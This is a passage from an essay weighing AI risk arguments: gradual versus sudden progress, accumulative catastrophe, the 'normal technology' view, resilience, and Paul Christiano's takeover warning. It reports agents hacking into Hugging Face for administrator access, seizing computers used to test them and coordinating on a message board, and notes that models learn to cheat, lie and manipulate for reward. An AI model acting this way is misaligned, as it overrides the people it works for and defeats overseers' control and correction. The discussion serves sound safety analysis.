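One weakness of this argument is that smooth progress can be fast. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports on a test made up of freelance jobs of about ten hours each. AI systems now do around 40% of them acceptably, up from fewer than 2% a year earlier. Even if that rise was steady, a developer who tested every six months would have seen the score rise by about 19 points between tests.

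A smooth average can also hide gradual improvement in a single skill, such as writing exploits. That skill can become dangerous without anyone noticing, either because nobody measured it or because evaluators counted only complete successes.

The events of 2026 support half of Ng's argument, that developers can spot problems. Anthropic discovered what Claude Mythos Preview could do before deciding who should have access. But developers can spot a problem without stopping it. OpenAI staff had noticed agents using an improvised message board about two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

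### One disaster or many smaller ones

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk. A decisive catastrophe is a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a highly capable AI system. In an accumulative one, smaller harms gradually weaken a society's institutions until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

Damage accumulates when it happens faster than people can repair it. Suppose a country can restore 100 hospitals a month after cyberattacks. It can keep up with 95 attacks a month, but at 110, ten more hospitals stay offline each month, and 120 are offline after a year. A 16% rise in attacks can therefore create a growing backlog without any sudden change in the attackers' abilities.

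Unplanned capabilities could contribute to either kind of catastrophe. A takeover would require one system, or a group of systems working together, to have several capabilities at a very high level. A catastrophe from accumulated damage requires much less ability, as long as many people or agents have it. It also doesn't require a shared goal, since ransomware gangs, political manipulators and misaligned agents could all weaken the same institutions without cooperating.

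Carlsmith's fifth premise covers part of this, because it includes the combined effect of many power-seeking systems. The accumulative account also includes misuse and ordinary accidents, which makes it broader but harder to test. Slow damage gives people many chances to respond, and societies have often recovered from years of war or economic decline. Defenders of this account have to explain why the damage would become permanent. The hospital example shows how a backlog could grow, but a government could still end it by hiring more technicians.

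### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, developed the strongest opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades. They argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

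They distinguish capability from power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their view that talk of "intelligence" and "superintelligence" confuses the two. A model might have more banking expertise than any director, but it has no power over a bank until somebody gives it authority or access. AI also makes people more capable, so the relevant rival to an AI system is a person helped by other AI systems.

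They also think that AI's effects will arrive slowly. After researchers invent a method, companies must turn it into products, and other organisations must change how they work before they can use those products well. Narayanan told Yascha Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026) that this would take decades rather than months or years. The pair's list of essays, *At a glance*, summarises a May 2025 essay as arguing that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts.

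The attack on Hugging Face is a hard case for this view. No customer had adopted the agents as a product, so slow adoption offered no protection. The agents got administrator access to Hugging Face's systems by hacking, without anyone granting it, which turned a capability directly into power. The distinction between capability and power is sound for many skills, but it is weakest for those Shevlane and colleagues call dangerous, because several of them are ways of getting access that nobody meant to give.

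In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also concede that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a single field such as hacking, because they had underplayed how uneven its abilities are.

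Kapoor and Narayanan still think much of their view has held up. The agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks, and the public reacted fiercely even though the damage was small. They take this as support for their claim that AI's effects develop continuously enough for society to respond. They argue that known methods of control, meaning technical limits on what agents can do whatever their aims, would have prevented the attack. They expect further spending on control to achieve more than further spending on alignment, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

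This is a good defence against the claim that the July attack showed that AI is uncontrollable, but it is less convincing about the future. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that controlling agents is an unsolved problem and that control will keep pace with capabilities only if companies and governments invest enough in it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their original claims, including that control without alignment is enough and that advanced AI will spread slowly.

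### Resilience against dangers nobody foresaw

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy but not of safety. He argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because its dangers emerge without even its developers knowing. In his view, this justifies extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. The pair replied in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

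They agree that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because criminals can use a new capability without the reorganisation that companies need. The risk depends on whether the capability helps attackers or defenders more. They want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, by testing the networks of schools and hospitals, paying people to report software flaws, and screening orders for synthetic DNA, among other measures.

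They argue against relying on restrictions, which they expect to fail soon. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A cheaper training method could defeat a policy that depended entirely on keeping dangerous models from the public, whereas better defences would make hospitals safer wherever an attack came from.

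Narayanan and Kapoor support this with the history of tools that search automatically for software flaws. For years, anyone has been able to download these tools, which find far more flaws than a person could. Defenders used them too, and software became safer. But this precedent fits Mythos Preview imperfectly. The older tools mainly cause crashes, whereas the model's biggest advance was in turning flaws into working attacks, which helps attackers more directly. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that AI may again give attackers the advantage for a time and that the transition will not be smooth by default.

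Resilience is a partial answer to Thompson. A hospital with good backups can recover from an attack by a model whose hacking ability surprised its developer. But the pair generally advise identifying specific risks and building defences against each, which nobody can do for a kind of danger they have not yet thought of. Broad measures, such as emergency stocks and well-staffed public health agencies, would help more with surprises. The pair also admit that governments have so far done little of this work.

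### Christiano's warning

On 9 November 2026, Paul Christiano said in a lecture in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that even the US president could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking for himself. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) contains the text of the lectures and a summary.

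He said that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be roughly even. He hopes the real figure is much lower, because he does not expect them to build it that way, but he considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic government policies. He has no quantitative model and says any number is a subjective opinion.

In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae. Those figures imply a risk of about 6% a year in the second and third years, so he already expected the annual risk to rise.

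Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as a longstanding believer that AI would advance relatively gradually and be made safe, so his alarm does not come from expecting sudden jumps.

- **AI research may soon speed up.** He thinks AI advanced mathematics more in October than in the previous decade, and that something similar could happen in machine learning. He puts the chance of a sustained acceleration at about two-thirds, up from a half two months earlier, but has low confidence in the data.
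- **Training rewards high scores.** Models learn to cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.
- **Companies may be unable to slow down safely.** Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes his worry that powerful systems would leak or be stolen while a company delayed their release, and that its risk assessments might not reveal a problem in time.

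The Hugging Face attack matters to his argument because it followed much the same course as an attempted takeover might, and the agents gained control of some of the computers used to test them. The two main differences, according to Christiano and Wiblin, were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

Those missing elements are close to what Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises require. The incident is therefore strong evidence that training can produce agents that cheat and seek access they should not have, but much weaker evidence that such agents would try to overpower humanity. Christiano's explanation of how the first behavior could lead to the second is plausible, since an agent trying to protect its score has a reason to stop people from correcting it. Nobody has yet seen an agent do this on a large scale.

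Christiano's three-year deadline depends heavily on the speed of AI research. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he considers machine learning similar to mathematics, though messier and more limited by computing power. Those differences could matter a great deal, because a computer can check a finished proof, while researchers often have to run an expensive experiment to find out whether an idea improves a model. But companies are investing far more in automating AI research than anyone invested in automating mathematics. Christiano also complains that the most important evidence is private. He said three METR researchers had spent weeks examining Anthropic's data and reached a conclusion similar to his, but could not publish the results.

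Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, while they improve security and learn how to stop safely later. Kapoor and Narayanan would regulate the pace mainly through standards for how companies organise and control their work. Both would have required OpenAI to isolate and monitor its agents better in July. They disagree about whether such measures will still work on much more capable agents. A company that builds those agents to find out takes the risk before it knows the answer.
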